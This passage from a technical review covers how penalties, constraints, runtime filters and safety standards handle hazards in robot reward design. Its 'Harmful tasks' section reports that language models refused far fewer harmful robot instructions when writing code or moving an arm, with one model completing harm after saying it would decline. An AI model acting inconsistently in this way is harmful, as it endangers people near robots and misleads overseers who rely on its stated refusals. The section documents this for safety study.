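A penalty term lowers the reward for high torque or abrupt commands but does not rule them out. Training settles on a policy that uses them whenever they add more task reward than the penalty subtracts, so how well the penalty protects the robot depends on its weight. Suppose the robot in the earlier invented example can stand still as well as run gently at 1.8 m/s or violently at 1.95 m/s. At each time step, its reward is the task score for running minus a weight times an invented figure for effort.

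| | Standing still | Gentle run | Violent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reward | 0 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Effort | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total with weight 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.81 | **0.89** |
| Total with weight 0.05 | −0.05 | **0.65** | 0.49 |
| Total with weight 0.3 | **−0.30** | −0.35 | −2.01 |

With a weight of 0.01, the violent run gets the highest reward, so the hazard remains even though the code includes a penalty. With a weight of 0.3, every option loses reward and standing still loses the least, so the robot learns not to move. The gentle run gets the highest reward only for weights between about 0.023 and 0.28. Below that range, the violent run's extra 0.14 of speed reward exceeds the penalty for its six extra units of effort. Above it, the effort penalty for either run exceeds its speed reward.

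Sometimes no penalty weight makes the gentle run earn the most. If the gentle run reaches only 1.45 m/s, its speed reward drops to 0.30. The violent run then earns the most at weights below 0.11, and standing still does at weights above it.

### The case for letting the model set the weight

The range of usable penalty weights depends on the speed reward. Multiplying the speed reward by ten moves the range to between 0.23 and 2.8, so a weight of 0.05 no longer prevents the violent run. A fixed weight can therefore work for one candidate in a reward search but not for another, which is a good reason to have one model write both the speed reward and the penalty, as DrEureka does.

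Even with both terms visible, the model can't work out the range from the code alone, because the ends also depend on how much effort each way of moving takes, and those numbers only come out of training. Eureka's feedback reports the size of each penalty after a run, so the model can correct a bad first guess. But the search selects reward functions by task score, so it mostly corrects guesses that hurt speed.

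### A bound in place of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning takes the weight out of the designer's hands. The designer states how much of the unwanted quantity is acceptable, and the training algorithm finds the weight:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here π is the policy and J_R(π) is its expected total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. C is a cost, such as the power the motors use, which the simulator computes at each time step alongside the reward. J_C(π) is the expected cost, either summed over the episode or averaged over its steps, and b is the bound. A designer can add more costs, each with its own bound.

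A common way to solve this is to turn the bound back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − b)

and after each round of learning it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (J_C(π) − b))

The step size β sets how fast λ changes. While the cost exceeds the bound, the bracket is positive and λ rises. Once the cost drops below the bound, λ falls, but never below zero.

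In the first version of the example, a designer would set b to an effort of 4 per step. Training starts with λ at zero, so the violent run scores higher and its effort of 10 raises λ. Once λ passes 0.023, the gentle run scores higher, the effort drops to 4 and λ stops rising. If someone multiplies the speed reward by ten, λ keeps rising until it reaches 0.23. This answers the objection to penalties added afterwards without a language model.

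A bound on the average still permits single violations. In the version where the gentle run earns only 0.30, a robot that runs violently a third of the time and stands still for the rest also averages an effort of 4, but earns 0.33. It satisfies the bound and beats the gentle run, even though the designer wanted to prevent violent running.

In a reward search, bounds would also prevent a candidate from winning a round by leaving out a limit. Eureka trains all its candidates with the same algorithm and settings, so the costs and bounds could be part of that shared setup, and the language model would write only the task terms.

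### ECO's energy bound

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, applied this method to BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. Their energy cost multiplies the torque of each leg joint by its speed and adds up the absolute values, which gives the mechanical power of the motors. For walking at 0.1 m/s they set the bound at 60 joules over a 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts. A second bound keeps the gait symmetrical by limiting how far the policy's commands differ when left and right are swapped. Without it, the robot walked unnaturally. (The paper prints the multiplier update with a minus sign, which contradicts its own objective.)

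For comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning with an energy penalty, and tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights failed to reduce energy use and high ones made the robot unstable, so that it often fell. None gave a satisfactory balance. On the real robot, over ten runs of ten seconds each, the results were:

| Method | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
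|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control, which plans each step from a physics model | 0.124 | 9.12 ± 5.00 |
| Reinforcement learning with an energy penalty | 0.126 | 3.91 ± 1.82 |
| ECO | 0.122 | 1.75 ± 0.85 |

ECO used less than half as much power as the policy with the penalty, at nearly the same speed. The robot also walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less shaking, although nobody had specified these changes. In DrEureka's running task, a similar improvement in movement required explicit posture targets.

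Huang and colleagues had to tune the bound. They first trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and found that it used about 100 joules. They then tried bounds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules to find the lowest at which the robot still learned to stay upright quickly. The bound needs tuning, but because it is in joules, it means the same thing whatever else the reward contains. The speed at which the multiplier adjusts mattered little, since step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all ended near 60 joules.

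Constrained training can have the same tuning problem as penalties if the method relies on fixed weights. Huang and colleagues tested one alternative that adds a barrier term to the objective. With a barrier weight of 1, the policy broke the energy bound, and with a weight of 10, it became so conservative that episodes got shorter.

Adding more limits also made learning harder. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell much sooner, and no algorithm met the self-collision limit. They suspect that a two-legged robot has few ways of walking that satisfy so many limits at once, since similar sets of limits had worked on four-legged robots. The final version of ECO therefore keeps ordinary penalties for self-collision, hard foot contacts, sliding feet and abrupt commands. Designers can't yet rely on training to succeed if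 they turn every item in a typical safety clause into an enforced limit.

The multiplier also works only during training. Afterwards the policy is a fixed network, and nothing enforces the bound. For walking at 0.2 m/s, the bound was about 3.3 watts. The policy used 2.85 watts in the simulator where it was trained, but moving it to another simulator, Gazebo, raised this to 3.51 watts, which is above the bound.

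A bound also limits only the quantity it is defined on. ECO's energy measure, for instance, leaves out the effort of holding up a load without moving.

### Limits on every time step

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with limits that apply to each joint at every time step. Its method, DeCap, limits action rate, acceleration, torque and joint speed on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The arms get much tighter limits than the legs, because the legs have to react to the ground and the arms mostly have to stay still. Arm joints are limited to 4 newton-metres of torque and 20 radians per second squared of acceleration, and leg joints to 20 and 600.

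Training can't forbid violations, because an untrained robot moves almost at random and would break the limits constantly. DeCap instead gives each time step a probability that the episode counts as over, in which case the robot receives no later reward. The probability is zero until a joint reaches 70% of a limit. For an arm joint, it is 37.5% at 85% of the limit and 50% at the limit, and it rises towards 100% as the violation grows.

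DeCap still uses a penalty, but the penalty is proportional to the reward the robot would otherwise receive. Multiplying the task reward by ten also multiplies the loss by ten. DrEureka's posture factors work the same way but reduce only the reward for a single time step, whereas DeCap reduces all the rewards that follow.

In simulation, Panchal and colleagues counted the time steps at which at least one joint exceeded its limit on action rate:

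| Method | Arms over the limit | Legs and waist over the limit | Error in following speed commands (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness penalty | 6.20% | 6.80% | 0.28 |
| Stronger smoothness penalty | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.30 |
| Leg limits applied to the whole body | 1.43% | 0.25% | 0.29 |
| DeCap | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.30 |
| DeCap with a steeper rise before the limit | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.35 |

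DeCap's violations are rare, at about one time step in 800 for the arms. Making the probability rise more steeply removes most of them, but the robot then follows speed commands less accurately. When the probability started rising at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and the arms exceeded their action-rate limit at 4% of steps.

Penalties also do well in the table. The stronger one, which adds a penalty on changes in the action rate itself, comes close to DeCap without any limits. The difference was bigger on the real robot, where DeCap's arm commands changed less than half as fast as those of the policy with the stronger penalty (0.10 against 0.25 radians per second), and the arms' acceleration was also less than half as high. With a 1.2 kg weight in the robot's right hand, DeCap finished all its runs unaided, while an operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy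 stable.

DeCap's advantage probably doesn't come from using a constraint alone. The version that applies the leg limits to the whole body also uses a constraint, but on the real robot its arm commands changed at 0.27 radians per second, slightly faster than under the penalty. DeCap differs mainly in giving the arms their own, tighter limits. A penalty with a heavier weight on the arms might have done as well, but Panchal and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

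Panchal and colleagues based the limits on measurements of an ordinary walking policy. They kept the leg limits near the legs' usual range and tightened the arm limits towards the lower end of the arms' range. The same limits worked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes, but they expect that a robot with different motors may need new ones.

### Penalties that the task cannot outbid

The four penalties that *SLAC* uses for every task are ordinary ones:

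−0.01 · ‖a‖² − 0.1 · ‖a − a′‖² − 0.2 · collision − 0.05 · force

where a is the current command and a′ the previous one. The last two quantities are 1 when the robot collides with something or meets excessive force, and 0 otherwise. A collision therefore costs as much as two changes in command of size 1, which is not a lot.

The order of training makes up for this. In simulation, under these penalties, SLAC learns a network that turns abstract codes into five-second movements. SLAC then freezes the network, and the real robot learns its task by choosing among the codes. However large the task reward, the robot can choose only from movements that the penalties have already shaped, so penalties that other rewards could outweigh in the first stage act much more like a limit in the second.

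A two-armed mobile robot used SLAC to learn four tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard or sweeping rubbish into a bag, with 50 minutes of training on each. It broke the safety rules five times in total, compared with 45 times for a method that learned from scratch on the same robot and 130 times for one that refined a policy from simulation. After training, SLAC succeeded in 33 of 40 trials, more than any other method in the comparison. Four of its five violations occurred in the task with an obstacle in front of the whiteboard, and the simulator used for the first stage had no such obstacle.

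These figures are for SLAC as a whole. The study includes no version trained without the safety reward, and the task rewards in the second stage also penalize collisions and large forces. Long, ready-made movements may prevent many accidents on their own, because the robot no longer tries out random commands ten times a second.

### A language model that writes the cost function

People chose the limits in all three of these systems. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the cost function from a rule in plain English. Their policies learn offline, from recordings alone. The recordings contain no accidents, because in practice an operator would stop the robot before one happened. A recording may end just before a collision, and that last moment is safe under the rule even though the robot's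 momentum already makes the collision unavoidable.

The system, PROCO, deals with this by training a second network to predict future states. The cost function marks which of these are unsafe, and the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to them. The predictions are reliable only over short periods, and by default PROCO predicts one step ahead. Defining unsafe states broadly helps because a robot heading toward a violation will then reach one within that step. The prompt therefore asks the language model to be "a little more conservative" than the rule and to count near-violations as unsafe.

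In one simulated task, a robot pushing a box has to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The model's first cost function set the hazard distance at 0.3 metres, with no margin, although its comments described the rules as conservative. For pillars it chose 0.45 metres. The function marked 2% of the safe recordings as unsafe, but Xue and colleagues wanted 10 to 30%. After they gave this feedback, the model doubled the hazard distance to 0.6 metres, and the function marked 40%. The third version used 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 for pillars. "More conservative" could evidently mean anything from no margin to double the required distance, and people settled the choice by setting a target percentage.

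Xue and colleagues also tested the wording, so theirs is one of the few studies to directly test a safety request in a prompt. They report a violation score averaged over 17 simulated tasks and count a task as safe if it scores 1 or below, although the stated goal is zero.

| Version | Average cost | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Without the request to be conservative | 1.51 | 0.17 |
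| With the request, but without checks and feedback | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Without the phrase "You are an expert python coder" | 0.68 | 0.15 |

Removing the request more than doubled the cost, while removing the irrelevant phrase about coding hardly changed it. Removing the checks was almost as harmful as removing the request, so the request was of little use unless someone measured what the model produced from it. Four of the 17 tasks account for about three quarters of the difference the request made, and in five tasks the cost was slightly lower without it. The version without the request may also have lacked the 10 to 30% target, in which case the wording alone may not explain the difference.

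Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three existing learning methods. The best of the three had an average cost of 10.70 and a task reward of 0.50 on its own. Adding PROCO reduced the cost to 0.60 and the reward to 0.14. The robots became much safer but did much less of their job, a milder case of the robot that stands still.

A model's interpretation of a clause is easier to check in a cost function than in a reward. A cost function gives a yes-or-no result for each state, so anyone with recordings can check it in minutes before training a policy, whereas checking the weight of a penalty takes a training run. However, the model can only use quantities that the robot observes, and the check is only as reliable as the data. In a task with a speed limit, the model had to widen its safety margin from 5% to 10% and then 15%, because the limit applied to the speed during each step but the observations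 showed only the speed at the end. Xue and colleagues point out that a human expert could write the function just as well, with more labour.

### Formal conditions that become penalties again

Conditions written in temporal logic seem precise, unlike vague requests. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, for example, language models proposed that the torque in every joint always stay within 18 newton-metres. Such conditions are easier for a person to read and object to than a page of reward code, and they make it easier to see later which ones a trained policy broke.

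The conditions then go back into a reward. For each one the system computes a margin, which for torque is 18 minus the largest torque in a recent stretch of time. It combines the margins into three groups and adds them up:

w₁ · tanh(safety) + w₂ · tanh(tracking) + w₃ · tanh(gait)

Tanh squeezes each group's margin into the range from −1 to 1. As a result, exceeding the torque limit by 10 newton-metres lowers the reward by practically the same amount as exceeding it by 5, and the safety group can never lower the reward by more than twice its weight. Good speed tracking can outweigh this penalty like any other. "Always" also covers only a window of 1 to 30 time steps of 0.02 seconds each. Longer windows mostly made learning worse. With one model's conditions, the share of successful runs fell from 100% with the shortest window to 28% with the longest, probably because an old violation keeps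 lowering the reward after the robot has corrected it.

The choice of conditions still depends on how a model interprets the prompt. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 received the same prompt. When the prompt prescribed no gait, the robot trained on GPT-5.5's conditions stayed up at every speed tested, up to 2.1 m/s, while the robot trained on Qwen's ended every run early at 1.6 m/s and above. When the prompt prescribed gaits, Qwen's conditions gave the better result at high speed. Both sets of conditions were legible and consistent with the expert recordings, so neither property could be used to predict which robot would fall.

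Each condition could instead become a constraint with its own bound, which would bring "always" closer to its usual meaning. ECO had trouble with five constraints, which suggests that this approach would be hard to use with a long list of conditions.

### Limits while the robot is running

All the methods so far act on the policy during training. A runtime filter works after training, between the policy and the motors, and changes any command that would break a limit. On the Go1, where torque depends mainly on the gap between a joint's target and actual angles, a filter can cap that torque at 10 newton-metres by keeping the target within 0.5 radians of the actual angle. If the policy outputs a target 0.8 radians from the actual angle, the filter reduces the gap to 0.5. The reward cannot override the filter because it is used only during training.

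A language model could translate "go easy on the motors" into a torque limit of 10 newton-metres, which a filter then applies to the robot's commands. The limit is exact and can be checked, but 10 is still the model's interpretation of the request, and the filter will enforce it even if it is wrong. If the robot needs 15 newton-metres to catch itself after a stumble, the filter will make it fall. A policy trained in simulation without the filter may also react badly when its commands are weakened, so the filter should be included in training too.

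Stopping the robot is the crudest response to a violation, and whether it is safe depends on the robot. The Go1's motor protection cuts power to save the motors, but a legged robot collapses without power. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely where it is.

The fixed limits in *ENPIRE* apply even when a coding agent misreads its instructions or writes a success test that rewards the wrong thing. What the robot tries to do within those limits depends on how the agents interpret the task. A gripper with limits on position and movement but not on force can still slowly crush what it holds.

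## Hazards a safety clause does not cover

DrEureka's prompts leave out several hazards besides contact force, and adding words would help with only some of them. A clause can reduce a hazard when four conditions hold:

1. **Wording.** The prompt names the hazard or clearly implies it.
2. **Variable.** The environment code contains a quantity that measures it. The instructions for the yoga ball reward forbid the model to introduce new input variables, so it has to work with what the code already provides.
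3. **Simulation.** That quantity responds to the robot's behaviour roughly as it would in reality.
4. **Frequency.** The hazard occurs often enough in training for the policy to learn from it.

The last two conditions follow from what training maximises. With a penalty of weight w, that is

J_task(π) − w · C(π)

where C(π) is the total cost that policy π incurs. If every policy has the same cost in simulation, the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best, however large w is. Rare events come close to this. Suppose a hazard strikes in one episode out of 100,000 and the policy learns from batches of 4,000 episodes. Then 96% of the batches contain no example of it.

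A clause can sometimes work without one of the conditions by using a proxy, such as a penalty on squared torque instead of motor temperature. Even when all four conditions hold, the penalty may be too weak, or the search may drop it.

The table applies the conditions to DrEureka's three reward prompts and the simulations behind them.

| Hazard | In the prompt | Variable in the code | Simulated | Frequent in training |
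|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor heat | Ball prompt only | Torque, not temperature | No | No |
| Loss of torque at speed | No | Torque and joint speed | Partly, in the ball task | Yes |
| Hard contacts | No | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| A ball that deforms | No | No | No | No |
| Crushed objects | No | Contact force at most | No | No |
| Bystanders | No | No | No | No |
| Sensor faults | No | No | None described | None described |

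Misuse is not in the table because there the harm is the task itself.

### Motor heat

The ball prompt mentions motors burning out, but the simulator does not model motor temperature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, had trouble with motor heat on the Unitree G1, which they trained to walk while unknown forces pull on its hands, even though their training accounted for torque limits. Before pulling on a simulated hand, their program calculates the largest force the arm can resist. For each joint, it takes the torque limit, subtracts the torque needed to hold up the arm, and divides the rest by the lever arm of the force. The smallest result is the maximum force. Under large forces, this check reduced the error in following arm positions from 0.61 to 0.36.

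On the real robot, the wrist motors quickly overheated, which limited loads to about 2 kg per arm. In a second simulator, which had the same torque limits but did not model heat, the same policy carried more than 3 kg in each hand while walking. The real motors couldn't sustain the torques, even though they were all within the limits.

Most of a motor's heat comes from its electric current, and torque is roughly proportional to current, so heat grows with the square of torque. If the wrist's torque is proportional to the load, 3 kg produces 2.25 times as much heat as 2 kg. A simple model of the temperature T is

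K · dT/dt = a · τ² − (T − T₀) / R

where τ is the torque, T₀ the temperature of the surroundings, K the motor's heat capacity, R its resistance to losing heat, and a a constant of the motor. Under constant torque, T approaches its final value with a time constant of R · K. If that is ten minutes and the final rise is 90 °C, a 20-second episode warms the motor by only 3 °C. Adding temperature to the simulator would therefore not be enough. Starting each episode with the motors at a random temperature would help, provided the policy also receives a temperature reading and can ease off when it is high.

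A penalty on squared torque discourages wasted effort, such as walking with deeply bent knees. It does little for a wrist that must hold a given load in a given pose, because gravity then determines the torque. The robot needs a lighter load, a different pose or a rest. Zhang and colleagues found that short bursts of force, as in pulling a cart, caused less trouble, so a limit on how much the robot may carry and for how long would address the problem directly.

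### Torque that falls with speed

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, which leaves less voltage to drive current. The torque available at speed ω is roughly

τ_max(ω) = min(τ_c, τ_s · (1 − ω/ω₀))

where τ_c is the torque at the motor's current limit, τ_s the torque the supply voltage would allow at standstill, and ω₀ the speed at which no torque is left. Take an invented motor with a τ_c of 30 newton-metres, a τ_s of 60 and an ω₀ of 30 radians per second. It can deliver 30 newton-metres at 10 radians per second, 20 at 20, and only 10 at 25. Many simulators use a fixed bound, here 30, at all three speeds.

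*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim et al., 2025) compares fixed and realistic motor limits in training a one-legged robot, weighing about 12 kg, to do a front flip. A policy trained with fixed limits completed the flip in its own simulator, but in a simulation with realistic limits, the leg rotated too slowly and landed before finishing the turn. A policy trained with the realistic limits completed the flip on the real robot. Kang and colleagues enforced these limits by capping every torque during training at what the motor could deliver, rather than by using a penalty.

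The failed policy had obeyed the torque limit in its simulator, so a clause like AnyBipe's "Do not exceed the torque limit" would not have helped, but a more specific one might have. The code usually contains both torque and joint speed, so a prompt writer who has the motor's data could supply the formula for its torque-speed curve and request a penalty on any torque above it.

How much this matters depends on the task. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing motor model of the four-legged robot Spot was good enough for most acrobatics but not for a triple backflip. For that, the team had to add the robot's power-limiting software, magnetic saturation and transmission losses to the model, and they fitted part of it to logs from the real robot. Running at 2 m/s is much less demanding. DrEureka's randomization scales motor strength, which covers weak motors in general,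 but it applies the same factor at every speed.

### Contact force and broken parts

Better wording would help most with contact force, because simulators compute it at every step, the reward code can usually read it, and robots touch things often. A clause that only mentions contact force still doesn't settle which force to measure or how much to allow.

Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, had to find the allowed force by experiment. Two robot arms pick up three magnetic blocks and join them into a U. The reward penalizes contact forces above a limit, because excessive force can break objects or trigger an electrical fault in the arms. The results for the limit between block and floor were:

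| Limit (simulator units) | Training steps to 90% success | On the real arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not reached in 3 billion | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.42 billion | Not reported |
| 2.5 | 1.22 billion | Chosen for the final system |
| 3.75 | 1.03 billion | Frequent faults |
| 5.0 | 0.84 billion | Frequent faults |

The faults became frequent at a limit of 3.0, so the usable range is narrow. The limit is in the simulator's own units, so no data sheet lists the right value and a language model could not supply it. Kataoka and colleagues found the value by running policies on real arms until the faults stopped.

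Kang and colleagues' first reward penalized the impulse at each contact but didn't account for the load on a gear in the ankle, which broke on landing after the second real flip. The ankle's two motors drive the foot through a closed linkage, which can redistribute an impact so that a smaller impulse at the foot doesn't mean a smaller load on the gear. The penalty, as printed, may also have been too weak. The reward for soft contact is proportional to exp(−100 · λ²), where λ is the impulse. This is practically zero for any λ above 0.3, so a hard landing and a much harder one earn almost the same reward.

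Kang and colleagues kept the impulse penalty and added another on the torque that the impact sends back into each motor. They also gave every severe overload a 50% chance of ending the episode, because an impact is so brief that a policy may otherwise learn to trade an occasional overload for later reward. The leg learned to land on one corner of its foot and roll. The peak load on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without damage. The flip counts alone are weak evidence, because a single gear failure in ten flips would fall among the first two by chance one time in five. The drop in measured load makes the improvement more credible.

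### Soft objects

The simulator that Ma and colleagues used cannot model a yoga ball that dents and bounces. GPT-4 had this information only when it chose the randomization, and in response it varied the simulated ball's bounciness between 0.4 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real robot then stayed on the ball for over four minutes outdoors, even when the ball was kicked and while it was losing air. Varying a property the simulator models can evidently compensate for one it lacks, although the outdoor runs are demonstrations without a count of failures.

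Sleiman and colleagues also succeeded with a box that was softer than the simulated one and had different friction. The G1 climbed up and down it in all five repetitions. The researchers left soft ground for future work.

In both cases, the soft object endangered the robot's balance. The robot can also damage the object, and randomization doesn't help with that. Squeezing a rigid simulated tomato leaves it unchanged, so nothing in the simulation distinguishes a firm grip from a crushing one. A penalty on grip force is a usable substitute for simulating the damage if someone knows how much force the tomato can take.

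### People near the robot

DrEureka's simulation for the running task contains a robot and the ground, and the one for the ball task adds a ball. Neither simulation includes a person, so no reward term could measure the robot's distance from one.

Simulating people would not be enough either, because DrEureka's policies take no visual input, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. A robot that cannot see can learn to move more slowly everywhere, but not to stop for a child. For hazards that require a reaction, the fifth condition is therefore that the robot can sense them in time.

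Halving a robot's speed removes three quarters of the energy of an impact, because that energy grows with the square of speed. A safety clause or the task description can request a lower speed, but the robot may still run into someone.

### Sensor faults

A reward function is a poor tool for dealing with bad sensors. In DrEureka's running task, the reward code takes speed and torso height from the robot's exact state in the simulator, so a misleading sensor reading changes the reward only if it changes the robot's behavior. The policy can learn to cope with bad readings under the same reward, as long as the simulator produces them.

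Ordinary camera noise causes an error of about a centimetre in locating the blocks. When Kataoka and colleagues simulated noise of that size in training, the real arms completed the U in 50% of 20 trials, compared with 10% without it. Adding the noise made training take about 1.8 times as long.

Sensor noise is present at every step, but sensors rarely stick or saturate. In simulation, an engineer can make these faults as common as training requires. Sleiman and colleagues trained with random noise around the true readings. On the real Spot, a motion sensor saturated in the middle of a barrel roll, and the robot still completed the roll. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the fault lasted only part of a 2.5-second movement.

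### Harmful tasks

A safety clause affects how a robot moves towards a goal that somebody else has chosen. If that goal is to hurt someone, moving smoothly and steadily makes the robot better at it. The operator can also delete the clause.

The remaining protection inside the prompt is that the language model may refuse. Li and colleagues' survey of programs for physical machines reports a test of seven frontier models in simulation. The models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests, 25% when they had to write robot code, and 18 to 19% when they commanded the arm's movements directly. The survey also describes a test with GPT-6 Astra on a real arm. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions when asked beforehand whether it would carry them out, but when it was controlling the arm it refused none and completed the harm in four.

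None of these tests involved writing rewards, which may be harder to police. A prompt about pushing a cylinder to a target position doesn't reveal what the cylinder contains or who is standing at the target. A reward search also requests 16 rewards per round, and one is enough to start a training run. If a model refused each request independently with a probability of 73%, it would refuse all 16 in only 0.7% of rounds. Real refusals are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher.

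Limits enforced outside the model don't depend on its judgement. Li and colleagues describe 110 simulated trials in which the instructions were designed to send a drone out of its permitted zone. The model declined 48 commands, the drone's server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone. Such a limit works when the harm is leaving the zone, but it would not stop a harmful flight inside it.

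### The precautions around DrEureka's robots

Ma and colleagues used a leash, rather than relying on the clause, to keep their yoga ball experiments in the lab safe. They had no stable pole to attach it to, so a person held the other end, level with the robot's centre of mass to avoid pulling upwards and helping it balance. The leash kept the robot within a safe radius and supported it if it fell. It also meant that a person was next to a robot whose training had not included people.

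Ma and colleagues limited the robot's speed outdoors. For the running task, they chose a target of 2 m/s, partly for safety, although the Go1 can go faster. They ran their pavement test where there were no pedestrians. The Go1's motor protection was another safeguard. They also see an advantage in DrEureka because, unlike some competing methods, it does not try out half-finished policies on the real robot.

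Careful researchers would take most of these precautions with any new controller, so the precautions show which hazards remained, not that the clauses failed. Using an empty pavement protects bystanders, whom neither the prompts nor the simulations included. Motor protection guards against electrical overload, which the running reward doesn't measure. The leash guards against falls, which training covered only up to the moment of falling. The robot receives no more reward after it leaves the ball, so training doesn't teach it to land gently.

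### Would a longer clause help?

One could argue that better prompts would solve this. Language models can identify overheating motors and broken gears as hazards, so a clause could list every hazard and have the model write a formula for each.

A few more sentences in a safety clause could cover some hazards. Contact force needs little more than a mention and a sensible limit. Squared torque is a reasonable proxy for heat when the robot can choose its posture. A penalty based on the torque curve could keep a policy within the motor's real range. DrEureka's running clause included none of these.

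But the useful details often come from experience with hardware. Kataoka and colleagues needed faults on real arms to learn that 2.5 was acceptable and 3.0 was not, and Kang and colleagues identified the right load after a gear broke. A clause written earlier would probably have named contact force in general, which Kang and colleagues' first reward already covered.

Each addition can also make the task harder to learn. When Kataoka and colleagues tightened their general force limit from 5.0 to 4.0, the training needed for 90% success tripled. At 3.0, the arms did not learn the task.

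Naming a hazard doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it either. Li and colleagues told coding agents to avoid obstacles while controlling a robot. The agents discussed the obstacles in their reasoning but still knocked them out of place in most episodes. These agents controlled the robot directly, so the result only suggests that models writing rewards might fail in the same way.

Covering soft objects, sensor faults and loads inside a linkage mainly requires a better simulator. A coding agent with permission to edit the simulator could do some of this work, and giving it that permission is a stronger proposal than lengthening the clause. The agent would still need measurements from the real machine, like those Sleiman and colleagues used for Spot. Long-term heating, bystanders and misuse require hardware limits or operating rules, such as a temperature cut-off, a fenced area, a maximum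 load, or a second person who approves the task.

### What safety standards require

Robot safety standards rely mainly on the machine's design and on protective devices. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, designers first remove hazards through the design itself, for instance with a weaker motor or a rounded edge. They then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions last. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots and requires a risk assessment of the particular installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby. A reward function is usually finished before anyone knows these details.

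Some requirements are easy to write as reward code. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of ISO 10218, gives limits for contact between robots and people. For sustained pressing, these limits include 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 newtons on the face. A reward could penalize any force above these values if the simulation included people.

The specification also has a formula for how far a moving robot must stay from a person. In simplified form, it is

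S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the robot takes to react, t_s the time it takes to stop, and b its braking distance. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot at 2 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over 0.5 seconds. The distance is 0.96 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.66 metres, before allowances for measurement errors. This could also become a penalty term, for a robot that can see people.

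A reward cannot specify how reliable a protection must be. ISO 13849-1 grades the control circuits behind protective functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one such failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence through testing alone would mean running a robot for about three million hours, or roughly 340 years, without a dangerous failure. For a circuit such as a stop circuit, engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates, duplicated circuits and built-in checks. They have no comparable method for a neural network that learned to avoid a penalty.

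The standards fit legged robots badly in one respect, because a conventional emergency stop ends with the power off, which makes a walking robot collapse. A robot on DrEureka's 86 cm high yoga ball would also fall off. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

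## Safety clauses in reward writing outside robotics

A reward search needs a simulator, a score and a model that writes code, but no robot, and researchers have also run such searches for cars and power grids. Some of their prompts ask for safe behaviour. Of the two best-documented studies, one on driving and one on power grids, neither included a run without that request, so DrEureka's test of removing it appears to have no counterpart outside robotics. But in both studies the simulator measures the main hazard and the search takes it into account, which was not the case in DrEureka.

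### Driving

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), the Eureka successor that maintains a population of rewards, used GPT-4 Turbo to write rewards for a simulated car. According to the prompt, the car should drive "without crashing, while maintaining smooth driving behavior", at 9 to 10.5 m/s and close to the centre of the road, and must not stay inactive.

REvolve ranks rewards partly by safety. People watch pairs of video clips and choose the better driver. In a version called REvolve Auto, a formula replaces the human judges, giving −1 for a collision and otherwise rating speed and lane position. A reward that doesn't account for crashes is unlikely to rank highly under either system, though the formula doesn't measure smoothness.

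The best reward from the version with human raters has a term for every request:

- −100 for a collision
- −10 for driving slower than 4.5 m/s
- otherwise, up to 2 for speed, 1 for lane position and 0.5 for smooth steering

The last line of the code then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so a crash gets the same penalty as one time step of slow driving. A crash also ends the episode. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a car that was getting 1 per step loses about 99 in future reward if it crashes. But a car stuck below 4.5 m/s gets −1 at every step, and a crash ends those penalties. If it can't get moving again soon, it gets more total reward by hitting the obstacle than by waiting behind it.

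The limit of 1 on the total reward also disables the smoothness term at many speeds. As printed, the speed term has the wrong sign and gives 1.76 outside the target range. This already exceeds the limit, so smooth steering adds nothing there. If the sign is a misprint, the same thing happens inside the target range instead. REvolve Auto's best reward has a similar flaw because it includes an unrequested term for a clear road ahead, which reaches the maximum by itself when nothing is within 20 metres.

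Human raters still ranked REvolve's driving well above driving trained on a hand-written reward and just below a human driver's. Heavier traffic was much harder. New policies trained in it on REvolve's best reward lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the hand-written reward and all 1,000 for the human driver. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision sometimes misses oncoming cars, which a better reward would not fix.

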